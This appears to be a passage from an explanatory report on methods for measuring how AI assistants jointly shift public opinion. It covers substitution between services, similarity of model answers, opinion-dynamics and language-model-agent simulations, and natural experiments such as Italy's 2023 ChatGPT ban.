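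Competition can reduce a firm's power to zero. In one of Hardt and colleagues' models, two firms each set a minimum score for accepting applicants. Applicants can raise their scores with some effort, as borrowers might improve their finances before applying for a loan, and they go to the firm with the lower minimum. The firms undercut each other until both have the lowest minimum they can set without losing money. If one firm then raised its minimum, applicants would go to the other and nobody would change their score. The model rules out lowering it further, because the firm would lose money. Since neither firm can change anyone's behaviour, each has zero power.

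This result would apply to persuasion only if users noticed that an assistant had become slanted and left at once. Users of the covert assistant in the eight-week experiment barely noticed its slant, so the result is a poor guide to subtle persuasion, where people have little reason to switch.

Firms could have a large joint effect on opinion even if each had zero power individually. Hardt and colleagues show this with a model in which users spread themselves evenly over many firms. If a monopoly could move opinion by 5 points on average, each of 100 equal firms could move it by only 0.05, and each firm's effect would approach zero as the number of firms grew. If all of them took the same action, they would together move opinion by 5 points. Hardt and colleagues discuss this as collusion, for instance between companies with the same owners. Assistants could produce the same result without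 any agreement if their makers trained them on similar text and rewarded similar answers.

### Where people go when a service disappears

Whether two assistants' effects overlap depends partly on what users do when they lose one. Suppose a share $r$ of adults use A, which changes their average support by $\tau_A$ points. If A disappears, a share $q$ of them turn to B, which would change their support by $\tau_B$, and the rest turn to nothing that affects their opinion. If users influence nobody else, the removal effect is

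$$r\,(\tau_A - q\,\tau_B).$$

Suppose 20% of adults use A, and both A and B raise their users' support by 10 points. If all of A's users switch to B, the removal effect is zero. If only half switch, the effect is 0.20 × (10 − 5) = 1 point. If all switch but B is instead neutral, the effect is 2 points.

Browsing records show how much people substitute assistants for search engines. Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, followed 2,041 American households that started using AI chatbots in 2022 and 2023. Their search engine use fell slowly and was more than 20% lower from about 20 weeks after adoption. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, found a larger drop in data from October 2024 to July 2025. Searches rose briefly when households adopted ChatGPT and were about 39% lower 20 to 30 weeks later.

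However, households chose when to adopt ChatGPT, and something else, such as a new job, might have led them both to adopt it and to change how they searched. Shi and colleagues therefore also studied what happened after 5 February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts. Households that gained access used ChatGPT more, but their conventional searches did not detectably change overall. Searches fell by 36% among households that had searched little beforehand.

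Assistants seem to replace conversations between people less readily. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) reports that after ChatGPT's launch, posts in forums for questions that a chatbot could answer rose by 5% relative to other forums, with a 95% interval that excludes a fall of more than 3.4%. But *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) cites research showing that new questions on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, fell by a quarter within six months.

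Outages show what people do when they lose a service. On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, all owned by the company now called Meta, went offline worldwide for about six hours. A chapter of *User Behavior in Digital Markets* (Valet, 2026), co-written with Dominik Rehse, studies the outage using tracking data from the devices of 14,000 people in the United States and Spain. For every minute that Spanish users lost on Meta's services, they spent 0.11 minutes more on other social media and 0.12 minutes more on other messaging apps, while their total time on the device fell by 0.37 minutes. In the United States, users spent 0.07 minutes more on other social media and 0.06 minutes more on other messaging apps, and their total time on the device fell by 1.3 minutes, more than the time they lost on Meta's services. Rehse and Valet suggest that Meta's notifications normally draw people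 to their phones, where they then open other apps.

People who already used rival services switched to them at about ten times the rate of those who didn't. Switching also took time. In the United States, other social media gained about 0.01 minutes for each minute lost in the first three hours and 0.12 minutes in the next three.

When an experiment pays one person to give up Facebook, that person's friends are still on it, whereas an outage cuts off everybody. An assistant is just as useful if nobody else has it, so its users can probably switch more easily than Facebook's can, and many already do. eMarketer's *Inside the genAI traffic pattern that’s causing ChatGPT to lose out* cites figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower showing that the flow of users from ChatGPT to Claude grew by nearly 50% between April and May 2026. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps on one marketplace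 for AI models often used several models at once. Some new models there took demand from rivals, while others mostly brought in new users.

Even so, people don't instantly replace a missing assistant. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examined 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 and found that share trading by individual American investors fell by 5.6% while the service was down. If these investors had all immediately got the same help elsewhere, trading should not have fallen. The paper notes that if some turned to other AI tools, the estimate understates the effect of AI as a whole. In the same way, the removal effect of A understates the joint effect of A and B.

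Several assistants occasionally fail at the same time. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* describes outages that affected ChatGPT, Claude and Grok at once for 93 minutes. This comes close to removing A and B together, but it is far too short to show how years of use have affected public opinion.

### How similar the assistants' answers are

When an assistant is removed and its users switch to another, the switch cancels the effect of the removal only if the new assistant changes their opinions in the same way. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 18 models to 279 open-ended questions. Its similarity score is 1 when two models' answers differ no more than two answers from the same model, and 0 when they differ as much as answers paired at random across all the questions. The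 models expressed similar content in different words, scoring 0.91 for overall meaning, 0.81 for the information in individual sentences and only 0.34 on one measure of shared wording. Between 2024 and 2026, successive models became more repetitive. They also became less alike on most of the measures that changed, but more alike in overall meaning.

Two answers to the same question can score as highly similar even when their ideas differ, because they share a topic and much of its vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a prominent claim that models converge on the same ideas. In the original study, a similarity above 0.8 counted as a sign of convergence, but 20% to 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas also passed that threshold. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some excess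 similarity remains, but the original study had no human answers for comparison.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) finds that different models' answers resemble one another more than different people's answers do. Answers from two models were still less alike (similarity of 0.75) than repeated answers from one model (0.86), so someone who switches assistants gets a little more variety than someone who asks the same one again.

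An assistant's choice of facts may affect opinions more than its wording does. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that models agreed with one another several times more than with readers about which sentences of a text were important. If this carries over to questions about the carbon tax, several assistants might emphasize the same two or three facts. However, in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 questions about current BBC stories to six chatbots and found that the chatbots relied on substantially different sets of websites.

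Progress in AI may not make assistants more diverse. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that more capable models behaved more alike in a simulated financial market. But trading decisions and similarity scores are only indirect evidence about persuasion. More direct evidence comes from Hewitt and colleagues' deliberation experiment, where six models had similar effects. This makes overlap a realistic possibility for the leading assistants, at least when nobody has instructed them to take a side.

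### The media as a cause and as a channel

Newspapers and an assistant can change opinion in the same months, so researchers have to separate their effects, which is difficult because each affects the other. Chatbots look up recent events on the web, and when Suzgun and colleagues turned web search off, the share of correct answers fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. An assistant's answer about the carbon tax may therefore largely summarize what journalists have written.

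Suppose support for a tax is 50% with neither the assistant nor a newspaper campaign for the tax, 52% with the campaign alone and 51% with the assistant alone. With both it is 55%, because the assistant passes on the newspapers' arguments to people who don't read the newspapers. Removing the assistant would lower support by 3 points and removing the campaign would lower it by 4, which adds up to 7 points even though their joint effect is only 5. Shapley values avoid this by averaging each one's effect alone with its effect when added to the other, which gives (1 + 3)/2 = 2 points for the assistant and (2 + 4)/2 = 3 for the campaign. A newspaper could still argue that the assistant only passed on its arguments, and a critic of the assistant could point out that its maker chose which newspapers to rely on.

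Assistants also influence the media. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers that found AI-generated text in about 9% of new articles, mostly without disclosure and disproportionately in smaller local papers. People who never use an assistant may read its arguments there. Political campaigns use assistants to draft speeches and leaflets. They and other organizations also write web pages in the hope that assistants will repeat them, a practice marketers call generative engine optimization. A company's assistant could start to favour the tax because a campaign had published such pages, even if the company had not changed the model.

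A study might compare regions where many people use the assistant with regions where few do. If newspapers in the high-use regions happen to favour the tax, ignoring their coverage would credit the assistant with the newspapers' effect. But statistically adjusting for the coverage would remove any part of the assistant's effect that came through articles it had helped to write. Adjusting only for coverage from before the launch avoids this second error, though it can't account for newspapers that later changed their position for unrelated reasons.

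Assistants may also affect which media survive. Shi and colleagues found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches, although a session isn't equivalent to a search. Websites that depend on advertising also made up a much smaller share of the visits from ChatGPT. A field experiment cited in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* found that the AI summaries above Google's search results reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%. Padilla and colleagues saw no drop in visits to news sites, but the chatbots they studied in 2022 and 2023 mostly couldn't look up current news. If local newspapers closed for lack of readers, the effect on opinion could take years to appear and would reach both users and non-users.

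### How climate researchers leave out one emitter

Climate researchers also have to attribute a shared result to one of many contributors. In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, Callahan and Mankin (2025) run a climate model with all the world's emissions, then again without those of one company, such as Chevron. The difference in temperature is the company's removal effect, which they use to calculate its contribution to extreme heat and the resulting economic losses.

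The method works better for temperature than for opinion because warming is roughly proportional to total carbon dioxide emissions. A tonne from Chevron has the same effect as a tonne from anyone else, so the estimate of a company's contribution is similar whether the company is left out or added first, and the companies' shares add up to about their combined warming. Overdetermination is a problem only when an outcome depends on crossing a threshold. If a heatwave is 0.5 °C above the temperature at which a power grid fails, and no single company added more than 0.1 °C, removing any one of them would not have prevented the failure.

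Researchers have also had many chances to test climate models. They can measure in a laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and compare decades of forecasts with the temperatures that followed. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, climate scientists predicted about half a degree of temporary cooling from its haze, and temperatures fell by roughly that much. Opinion-dynamics models have no comparable record of predicting how a country's views change when a major source of influence appears or disappears.

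## Simulating the world without the assistant

An *opinion-dynamics model* uses mathematics or simulation to describe how people revise their opinions when influenced by others. With a good model of a whole country, researchers could rerun its recent past without the assistant, which no experiment can do. The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a model, which specifies whom people listen to and how they respond.
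2. Fit it to data from the real world, where people have the assistant, by adjusting the model's numbers until it reproduces the opinions that pollsters observed.
3. Remove the assistant's influence from the model.
4. Run the model again with the same starting opinions and the same outside events.
5. Subtract the average opinion in this run from the average in the run with the assistant.

The result is the model's estimate of the total effect.

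Most models build on one of three rules. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) describes the DeGroot rule, under which each person's next opinion is a weighted average of the opinions of the people around them. The Friedkin–Johnsen rule also gives some weight to the person's starting opinion, so disagreements can last. Under bounded-confidence rules, people average only with those whose opinions are already close to their own, so a population can split into camps that no longer influence each other.

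### A two-person example

Suppose opinions on the carbon tax run from 0 (neutral) to 1 (strongly in favour), and the assistant always argues for 1. Anna and Bilal both start at 0. Under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, Anna gives a weight of 0.3 to Bilal's opinion, 0.2 to the assistant and 0.5 to her own starting opinion. Bilal never uses the assistant, and divides his weight equally between Anna and his own starting opinion. Since both starting opinions are 0, they drop out, and the two people's opinions settle where

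$$A = 0.3B + 0.2 \cdot 1, \qquad B = 0.5A .$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $A = 0.15A + 0.2$, so $A = 0.2/0.85 \approx 0.24$ and $B \approx 0.12$.

Removing the assistant frees the 0.2 of Anna's weight that it used to have, and the model has to put that weight somewhere.

| Where Anna's freed weight goes | Anna's opinion without the assistant | Effect on Anna | Effect on the average of the two |
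|---|---|---|---|
| Back to her starting opinion, 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| To a broadcaster at 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| To a second assistant at 1 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is a small example of overdetermination. With a tolerance of 0.1 on the average, the assistant breaks the rule in the first row and complies in the other two. Polls can't show which row is right, because they are taken in the world where Anna still has her assistant. Researchers need other evidence, such as outages, to learn what people turn to when a service disappears.

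### Whether a good fit to the past is enough

The main argument for simulation is that a model that reproduces observed history can be trusted to estimate what would have happened without the assistant. If it has tracked a country's opinions through five years of elections, it has probably captured how people there influence one another. A model that can't reproduce the past is a poor guide to that alternative, and models are getting better at reproducing it. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) describes a recent system, OpinioNet, that outperformed the Friedkin–Johnsen and bounded-confidence rules on real opinion trends from social media.

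But several models can reproduce the same history and still give different results for the world without the assistant. Suppose Anna may also have been listening all along to a broadcaster at 0.5, and researchers don't know how much weight she gives it. In the next table, the rest of her weight is on her starting opinion, which also receives the weight freed by removing the assistant.

| Anna's weight on the assistant (at 1) | Her weight on the broadcaster (at 0.5) | Her opinion with the assistant | Without it | Effect |
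|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |

In every row, the assistant and the broadcaster together add 0.2 to Anna's opinion at each step. The three models therefore predict the same opinion for her in every week, including the weeks before it settled, so no amount of polling could show which model is correct. Yet the assistant's share of her change of mind ranges from all of it in one model to none in another.

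The best reply is to test the models on changes in the assistant, because more years of the same history won't help. Suppose an update moves the assistant's position from 1 to 0.5 while the broadcaster's stays the same. Anna's opinion should then fall to 0.12 under the first model, fall to 0.18 under the second, and stay the same under the third. This test works only if nothing else that affects Anna's opinion changes at the same time. A randomised experiment is safer, because researchers can measure the assistant's influence on its users directly and need the model only to estimate how that influence spreads. If neither is available, researchers can still report the range of answers from all the models that fit, here 0 to 0.24.

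### A model that learns how people change

Researchers can also train a neural network to learn from people's behaviour how their preferences change. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) does this for systems that choose which videos, posts or products people see. The method needs records of which items each person was offered and which they picked. The network predicts a person's current preferences from their history. A fixed formula, the *choice model*, then converts those preferences into the probability that the person will pick each item on the next list. Training adjusts the network until its predicted choices match the real ones.

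The program forecasts how a person's preferences would develop under a recommender that nobody has used yet. It predicts the person's preferences, draws a list from the new recommender and simulates a choice from it. It then adds the choice to the person's history and repeats the process.

The researchers' ideal baseline was how preferences would develop in someone who could access and take in all content. Since nobody can, they simulated a recommender that picks items at random, and called the changes under it *natural preference shifts*. This removes the recommender's goals, but people still choose from the lists it gives them. For an AI assistant, the closest equivalent would be one that chose its sources at random, which is more like the "neutral version" baseline than "never launched".

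Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. The network reproduced the general pattern of natural preference shifts fairly well, although its training data came from other recommenders. They then scored each recommender by how well its suggestions suited the preferences users would have had under the random recommender. A low score means the recommender has pulled its users far from the baseline.

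| What the recommender was trained to do | True score | Score estimated by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise engagement | −1.09 | 2.05 |
| Maximise engagement while suiting users' initial and natural preferences | 4.57 | 3.88 |

The network correctly ranked the second recommender as closer to the baseline, but it badly underestimated how far the first had moved its users and got the sign of the score wrong. A company could use such a model to choose between two designs. A rule with a fixed tolerance, however, depends on the size of the effect, and the model got that wrong for the recommender the rule would need to flag.

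Real people may also be harder to model than these simulated ones, whose preferences followed a single rule from economics. The researchers have to assume a choice model, and that assumption could be wrong. When they deliberately used a wrong choice model, the network became worse at predicting choices. Choices are observable in real data, so researchers could use these prediction errors to improve the choice model.

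### Scripted users on the real YouTube

Auditors can script users and run them on the real recommender instead of simulating it. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues did this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), using the viewing histories of 125 Americans from 2021 and 2022. They deliberately included many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the history. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations: one took the top suggestion in the sidebar, one took a random suggestion from the sidebar, and one took a random suggestion from the homepage.

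On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The gap was small for people who mostly watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right videos disappeared from their sidebar recommendations after 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

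Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mostly explain what they watch, and that the recommender has, if anything, a moderating effect. This is good evidence against the claim that YouTube's current recommendations push viewers towards extremes. But applying a collective-effect constraint requires knowing what people would choose if there had been no recommender, and the scripted accounts show what the recommender does without a person's choices. A viewer's taste for partisan videos in 2021 could be partly due to years of earlier recommendations, just as people on X kept following accounts that the algorithm had led them to. The researchers note that YouTube changed its algorithm substantially in 2019, and that nobody can recreate the older version to test it.

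Scripted accounts also have no opinions, so the experiment measured what they watched, not what anyone came to believe. Auditors could use the same method on an assistant by giving accounts different conversation histories and having each account ask it the same questions about the carbon tax. They would learn what the assistant tells different people, which an opinion-dynamics model needs as an input, but not how much those people's opinions would change.

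### Populations of language-model agents

Some recent simulations represent people with *agents*, language models instructed to play particular characters. The agents exchange arguments in ordinary language, so a simulated assistant can also argue in words instead of adding a fixed number to someone's opinion.

In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions about controversial statements, such as whether parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. In some discussions, the participants talked only to one another, and in others they also consulted an AI. Neutral AIs had more influence in like-minded groups than in mixed ones. AIs that took the user's side or opposed it had more influence if they were given the user's profile. Language models played the people as well as the AI, so the researchers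 treat these results as hypotheses to test on humans.

The opinions of such agents change even without an assistant or a campaign. Nasim and Fay (2026) measured this in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*. Their populations had 30 agents, each of which read the posts of four others and rewrote its own opinion every round. For 25 rounds, campaign agents sent some of them messages for or against a claim, and eight rounds without campaign messages followed. Nasim and Fay also ran populations with the same networks, personas and starting attitudes but no campaign. A separate language model then scored every opinion from −1 (rejects the claim) to 1 (accepts it).

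Without a campaign, average opinion fell by 0.15 on the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, and rose by 0.15 on the true claim that vaccination has greatly reduced childhood deaths. Starting attitudes were the same for every claim, so they don't explain the difference. When campaign agents for both sides were active on the MMR claim, this *baseline drift* accounted for about two fifths of the total change in average opinion. Someone who only compared opinions before and after would have attributed the whole change to the campaigns.

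The agents' opinions also became more alike. Without any campaign, the variance fell by 29% to 45%, depending on the claim, and the size of the fall was unrelated to how far the average opinion had drifted. Campaigns reduced the variance further.

The matched runs can't correct for a campaign that argues the wrong side. On the MMR claim, 97% of the messages from the agent assigned to support it argued that it was false, so both campaigns were against the claim. Researchers who simulate a biased assistant need to check that its messages argue for the side it was assigned.

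### How the baseline depends on the language model

Drift also varies with the language model that plays the agents. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had groups of ten agents discuss electric vehicle subsidies for 20 rounds. In control runs, the agents answered the same survey every round but did not write statements or hear from the others. Opinions in every group started with a standard deviation of 0.47 on a scale from −1 to 1.

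| Model playing the agents | Final spread with discussion | Final spread without discussion | Apparent effect, from start to finish | Effect compared with no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 | −0.13 | −0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 | −0.31 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 | −0.11 | +0.09 |

Compared with no discussion, discussion brought agents closer together only for GPT-4.1. It made almost no difference for Opus 5, whose agents converged just from answering the survey repeatedly, and it kept Sonnet 5's agents further apart. If we compare only the start and finish, discussion seems to bring all three groups together. Cau and colleagues also found that switching language models changed how opinions developed in comparable networks. A simulated country could therefore become more divided or more united without the assistant, depending on which model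 simulates its citizens.

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues then fitted the classical rules to these discussions. They had every agent's opinion in every round, which is better data than any pollster has, but they couldn't tell the best-fitting rules apart for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the six language models. For some of the others, the best-fitting rule changed with the topic or the number of agents.

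Predicting one round ahead was also much easier than predicting a whole discussion. For Sonnet 5, the best model's typical error was 0.09 when it started each prediction from the agents' true opinions in the previous round. When it had only their starting opinions, the error was 0.24, hardly better than the 0.26 from assuming that nobody would change their mind. Simulating a world without the assistant requires predicting a whole discussion, because there are no true opinions along the way to correct the model.

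Models can disagree even more about what happens after an influence stops. Nasim and Fay replayed their campaigns to a population that followed a bounded-confidence rule, with the same network, starting attitudes and timing of messages. Their version of the rule pulls everyone 30% of the way back to their starting opinion each round, so only about $0.7^8 \approx 6\%$ of an effect remains after eight rounds without campaign messages. Among the language-model agents, the effect mostly remained.

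A regulator would draw opposite conclusions from these two populations about whether an assistant's influence would fade after a shutdown. The researchers hadn't fitted the bounded-confidence rule to the agents, so the disagreement isn't between two equally good fits. Human experiments fall somewhere in between. In the persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues, less than half of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month, but a round in the simulation doesn't correspond to any particular number of days.

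### Simulated people who become someone else

Subtracting one run from another makes sense only if both contain the same people. With language-model agents, giving both runs identical character descriptions doesn't guarantee this, as Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) show in *The Illusion of Intervention*. In one of their examples, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to a health coach. The model may infer that he is a serious athlete if the coach gives technical advice about training, but that he is less active if the coach speaks in general terms. The two runs then contain different men, whose answers could differ even if neither coach had any effect.

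Random assignment prevents this problem with real people because they already have an exercise history when they meet the coach. A language model fills in a simulated person's missing details as it goes, using everything in the conversation, so the result resembles a comparison between people who chose the assistant and people who didn't.

To detect this *persona drift*, the researchers ask the agents about traits that the treatment couldn't change in a real person, such as race. They measure how much the answers differ between two versions of an experiment with the total variation distance,

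$$\mathrm{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{z}\bigl|\,P_1(z) - P_0(z)\,\bigr| ,$$

where $P_1(z)$ and $P_0(z)$ are the shares of agents who give answer $z$ in each version. If 70% of the agents describe themselves as white in one version and 60% do in the other, the distance is 0.10. It should be close to zero, apart from chance differences. The researchers found substantial distances for most of the models they tested, both in opinion surveys and in conversations where an assistant recommended or criticised a book or film.

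Their partial remedy is to add details to each description, so that the model has less to fill in. In the survey test, this reduced the drift. The estimated effects also changed before levelling off, which suggests that drift had distorted the original estimates. General details such as region and income made the drift worse at first for several models, but questions related to the survey topic helped. In the conversations, the remedy worked for only some models. A simulation of the carbon-tax debate should therefore specify each agent's views on energy and climate, as well as age and sex, before the assistant enters the conversation.

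### Tests against human discussions

Researchers can also check whether groups of agents change their opinions as groups of people do. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) used a 2017 deliberative poll in which South Korean citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They created 498 agents from the records of respondents to the poll's first survey, including their age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments, then debated in groups of six. The researchers ran the agents on six language models in turn.

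Among the real citizens who took a side, 57.0% initially wanted to resume construction, compared with 59.3% after receiving information and 59.2% after three days of deliberation. The agents' initial share ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the language model. Their debates changed it by up to 18 points, and all six populations ended with a majority for halting construction.

The real event involved experts and moderators and lasted much longer than the simulated one, so some difference was likely. But the simulated agents may not have influenced one another at all. In a control version where each agent saw only its own earlier statements, the final shares differed from those in the debates by at most 9 points, and by much less for most models. In a separate test on other policy questions, five of the six models ended with nearly the same division of opinion whether or not the agents could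 read one another's statements.

This matters for estimating spillover because, in the amplification model, the total effect depends heavily on $\gamma$, how strongly people respond to one another's opinions. If agents change their minds just as much when they are alone as when they debate, their debates provide little evidence about $\gamma$ among real people, however lifelike the arguments seem.

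When Jang and colleagues told each agent how its real counterpart had answered the first survey, the agents' final shares came closer to the citizens', mostly because the agents stuck to the side they were given. Such agents would reproduce a panel whose opinions barely changed, but that wouldn't show that they would respond realistically to an assistant.

Training the agents on human discussions works better. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded 2,788 Americans discussing 107 topics in groups of four, and created an agent to imitate each person. People's private opinions converged only slightly, with the standard deviation within groups falling by an average of 0.10 on a six-point scale. Among agents based on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, it fell by 0.34. After the researchers trained the model further on transcripts of human discussions, the drop was 0.06, much closer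 to the human result. The improvement also held for topics absent from the training data.

So excessive agreement among language-model agents is avoidable, and a simulation trained this way is more trustworthy than one that relies on character descriptions alone. The trained agents still mispredicted which individuals would change their minds and by how much. The evidence also comes from half-hour sessions between strangers who had no assistant to consult. A closer test of the removal procedure would compare real groups with and without an assistant and check whether agents could predict the difference.

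### AI influence in the training text

A language model's training text affects how agents built on it behave. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) had pairs of agents discuss topics from climate change to pizza. For most of the models they tested, the model's default opinion influenced an agent more than the other agent did. They then trained versions of one model on Telegram messages that expressed different opinions about climate change. The opinion the agents settled on shifted towards the messages in each version's training data.

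Recent text may already carry the influence of AI assistants. Some newspaper articles contain AI-generated text, and Grisold and Schneider cite research showing that phrases typical of language models are spreading into human speech and writing. If people's published opinions have also shifted, agents trained on them will represent a public that AI has influenced for years. That influence would be present in the runs both with and without the assistant, so subtracting one from the other would cancel it. The estimate would then be closer to the effect measured against a "switched off today" baseline than to the effect measured against a "never launched" baseline. Nobody can infer the size of this problem from the Telegram experiment, because its messages were far more opinionated than ordinary text.

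Researchers could keep the assistant's influence out of the simulation by using a model trained only on text from before AI assistants became common. That text wouldn't cover later elections, wars or hot summers, so they would have to supply five years of news. They would also have to decide which of those stories newspapers would have published without the assistant, and in what words.

Training a model only on old text would also prevent it from passing a historical test by remembering the answer. When Jang and colleagues asked directly, all six of their language models correctly answered that the South Korean panel had recommended resuming construction. Changing the plant's name didn't bring the results more than 2 points closer to the real panel's, so recall of the outcome doesn't explain why the agents failed to match the panel. But if they had matched it, the researchers would have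 needed the same check to tell whether the agents had predicted the result or recalled it.

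## Bans, outages and staged launches as comparisons

A *natural experiment* is an event outside the researcher's control that gives some people access to something and denies it to comparable others. Governments have blocked AI assistants, servers have failed, and companies have launched products in some countries months before others. These events let researchers observe what real populations do without an assistant instead of simulating it. Researchers still have to make an assumption about how the compared places would have changed without the event.

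### Difference-in-differences and synthetic control

Suppose a company launches an assistant in Country A at the start of year 4, while Countries B and C never get it. Pollsters measure support for a carbon tax at the end of each year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (assistant from year 4) | 46% | 48% | 50% | 54% |
| B | 44% | 45% | 46% | 48% |
| C | 48% | 51% | 54% | 58% |
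| Half B, half C | 46% | 48% | 50% | 53% |

*Difference-in-differences* subtracts the change in a comparison country from the change in the country with the assistant. With B as the comparison, the estimate is

$$(54 - 50) - (48 - 46) = 2 \text{ points}.$$

Lasting differences between the countries cancel because the calculation uses only changes. Anything that raises support equally in both, such as a hot summer across the continent, also cancels. The method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the assistant, support in A would have risen by as much as it did in B. Nobody can check this for year 4, but the earlier years provide some evidence. A had been gaining 2 points a year and B only 1, so B is a poor comparison. C is no better, since it had been gaining 3 points a year. Using it would give an estimate of zero.

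*Synthetic control* builds a better comparison by mixing several countries, with weights chosen to best reproduce A's history before the launch. Here an equal mix of B and C matches A in all three years, then reaches 53% in year 4, so the estimated effect is 1 point. This assumes that a mix that tracked A before the launch would have kept tracking it without the launch. That is more believable after a long, close match than after three polls, because with enough countries, some mix will fit three numbers by chance.

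Both methods also require that nothing else changes opinion in A alone in year 4, and that A's assistant doesn't change opinion in B and C. Any effect that reached all three countries equally would be part of the missing intercept.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users in Italy. Access returned on 28 April, after OpenAI responded to the concerns. The ban covered only ChatGPT, so GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes programmers' code, kept working.

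Researchers studied how Italy's ChatGPT ban affected programmers because GitHub, the website where many of them store and share code, records the time of every public action. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared about 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. Among those who listed an organisation on their profile, the chance that an Italian published a new software release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two working days of the ban, about half the average of 2.4%. Releases then recovered, and the total number of actions on GitHub did not change detectably.

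A year later, the same researchers replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and covered four working days on either side of the ban. They found no overall effect on output, but less experienced Italians became about 2 percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day, from an average of 23%, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. One possible reason is that ChatGPT had been giving novices faulty code that took time to fix.

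Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached the opposite conclusion about novices. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks, four of them during the ban. Italians' output, counted as new projects, code updates and proposed changes, fell by 6.4% during the ban, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 10%. It fell by 15.2% among the quarter of users with the newest accounts and did not change significantly among the rest.

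Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few to show the real effect. But their estimate for the first week of the ban, which includes the same four days, is a fall of 7.9%, so the length of the study can't be the whole explanation. The two teams also used different comparison countries, counted output differently and separated novices from experts differently. It isn't clear which of these choices matters.

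Two accounts of Italy's ChatGPT ban disagree about which other chatbots Italians could use at the time. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Bard were still accessible. According to Bonabi and colleagues, Bard didn't reach the European Union until July 2023 and Claude didn't reach Europe until May 2024. The second account is more convincing because it gives launch dates. If it is right, the ban came close to removing all general-purpose chatbots, and its effect would be a poor guide to the effect of removing one assistant today, when users can move to a rival.

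### Getting around the block

Some Italians kept using ChatGPT during the ban. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a connection appear to come from another country, and the Tor network hides where a user is. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used a form of synthetic control to estimate, from other EU countries, what Italians would have done without the ban. Google searches about VPNs, measured on an index from 0 to 100, were 52 points higher than expected on the first working day and averaged 21 points higher over the week. Use of Tor "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder to block, was about 9% higher than expected, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed.

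When people evade a ban, its measured effect shrinks. If a third of users kept their access, a ban that changed everyone else's output by 9% would change average output by only 6%. Researchers can't tell from VPN searches how many people used one successfully, so they can't simply scale the estimate back up.

### From code to opinion

The Italian studies show that a ban can interrupt the use of an assistant enough to change what some people do, but they contain no evidence about what Italians thought. Coding is also much easier to study than opinion, because a programmer who loses a tool may work more slowly the same afternoon, whereas opinions can outlast the assistant that changed them. In the earlier newsletter example, a month-long ban would undo only 1.08 points of the assistant's 5-point effect. ChatGPT had also launched just four months before Italy banned it, so it had had little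 time to influence anyone's politics.

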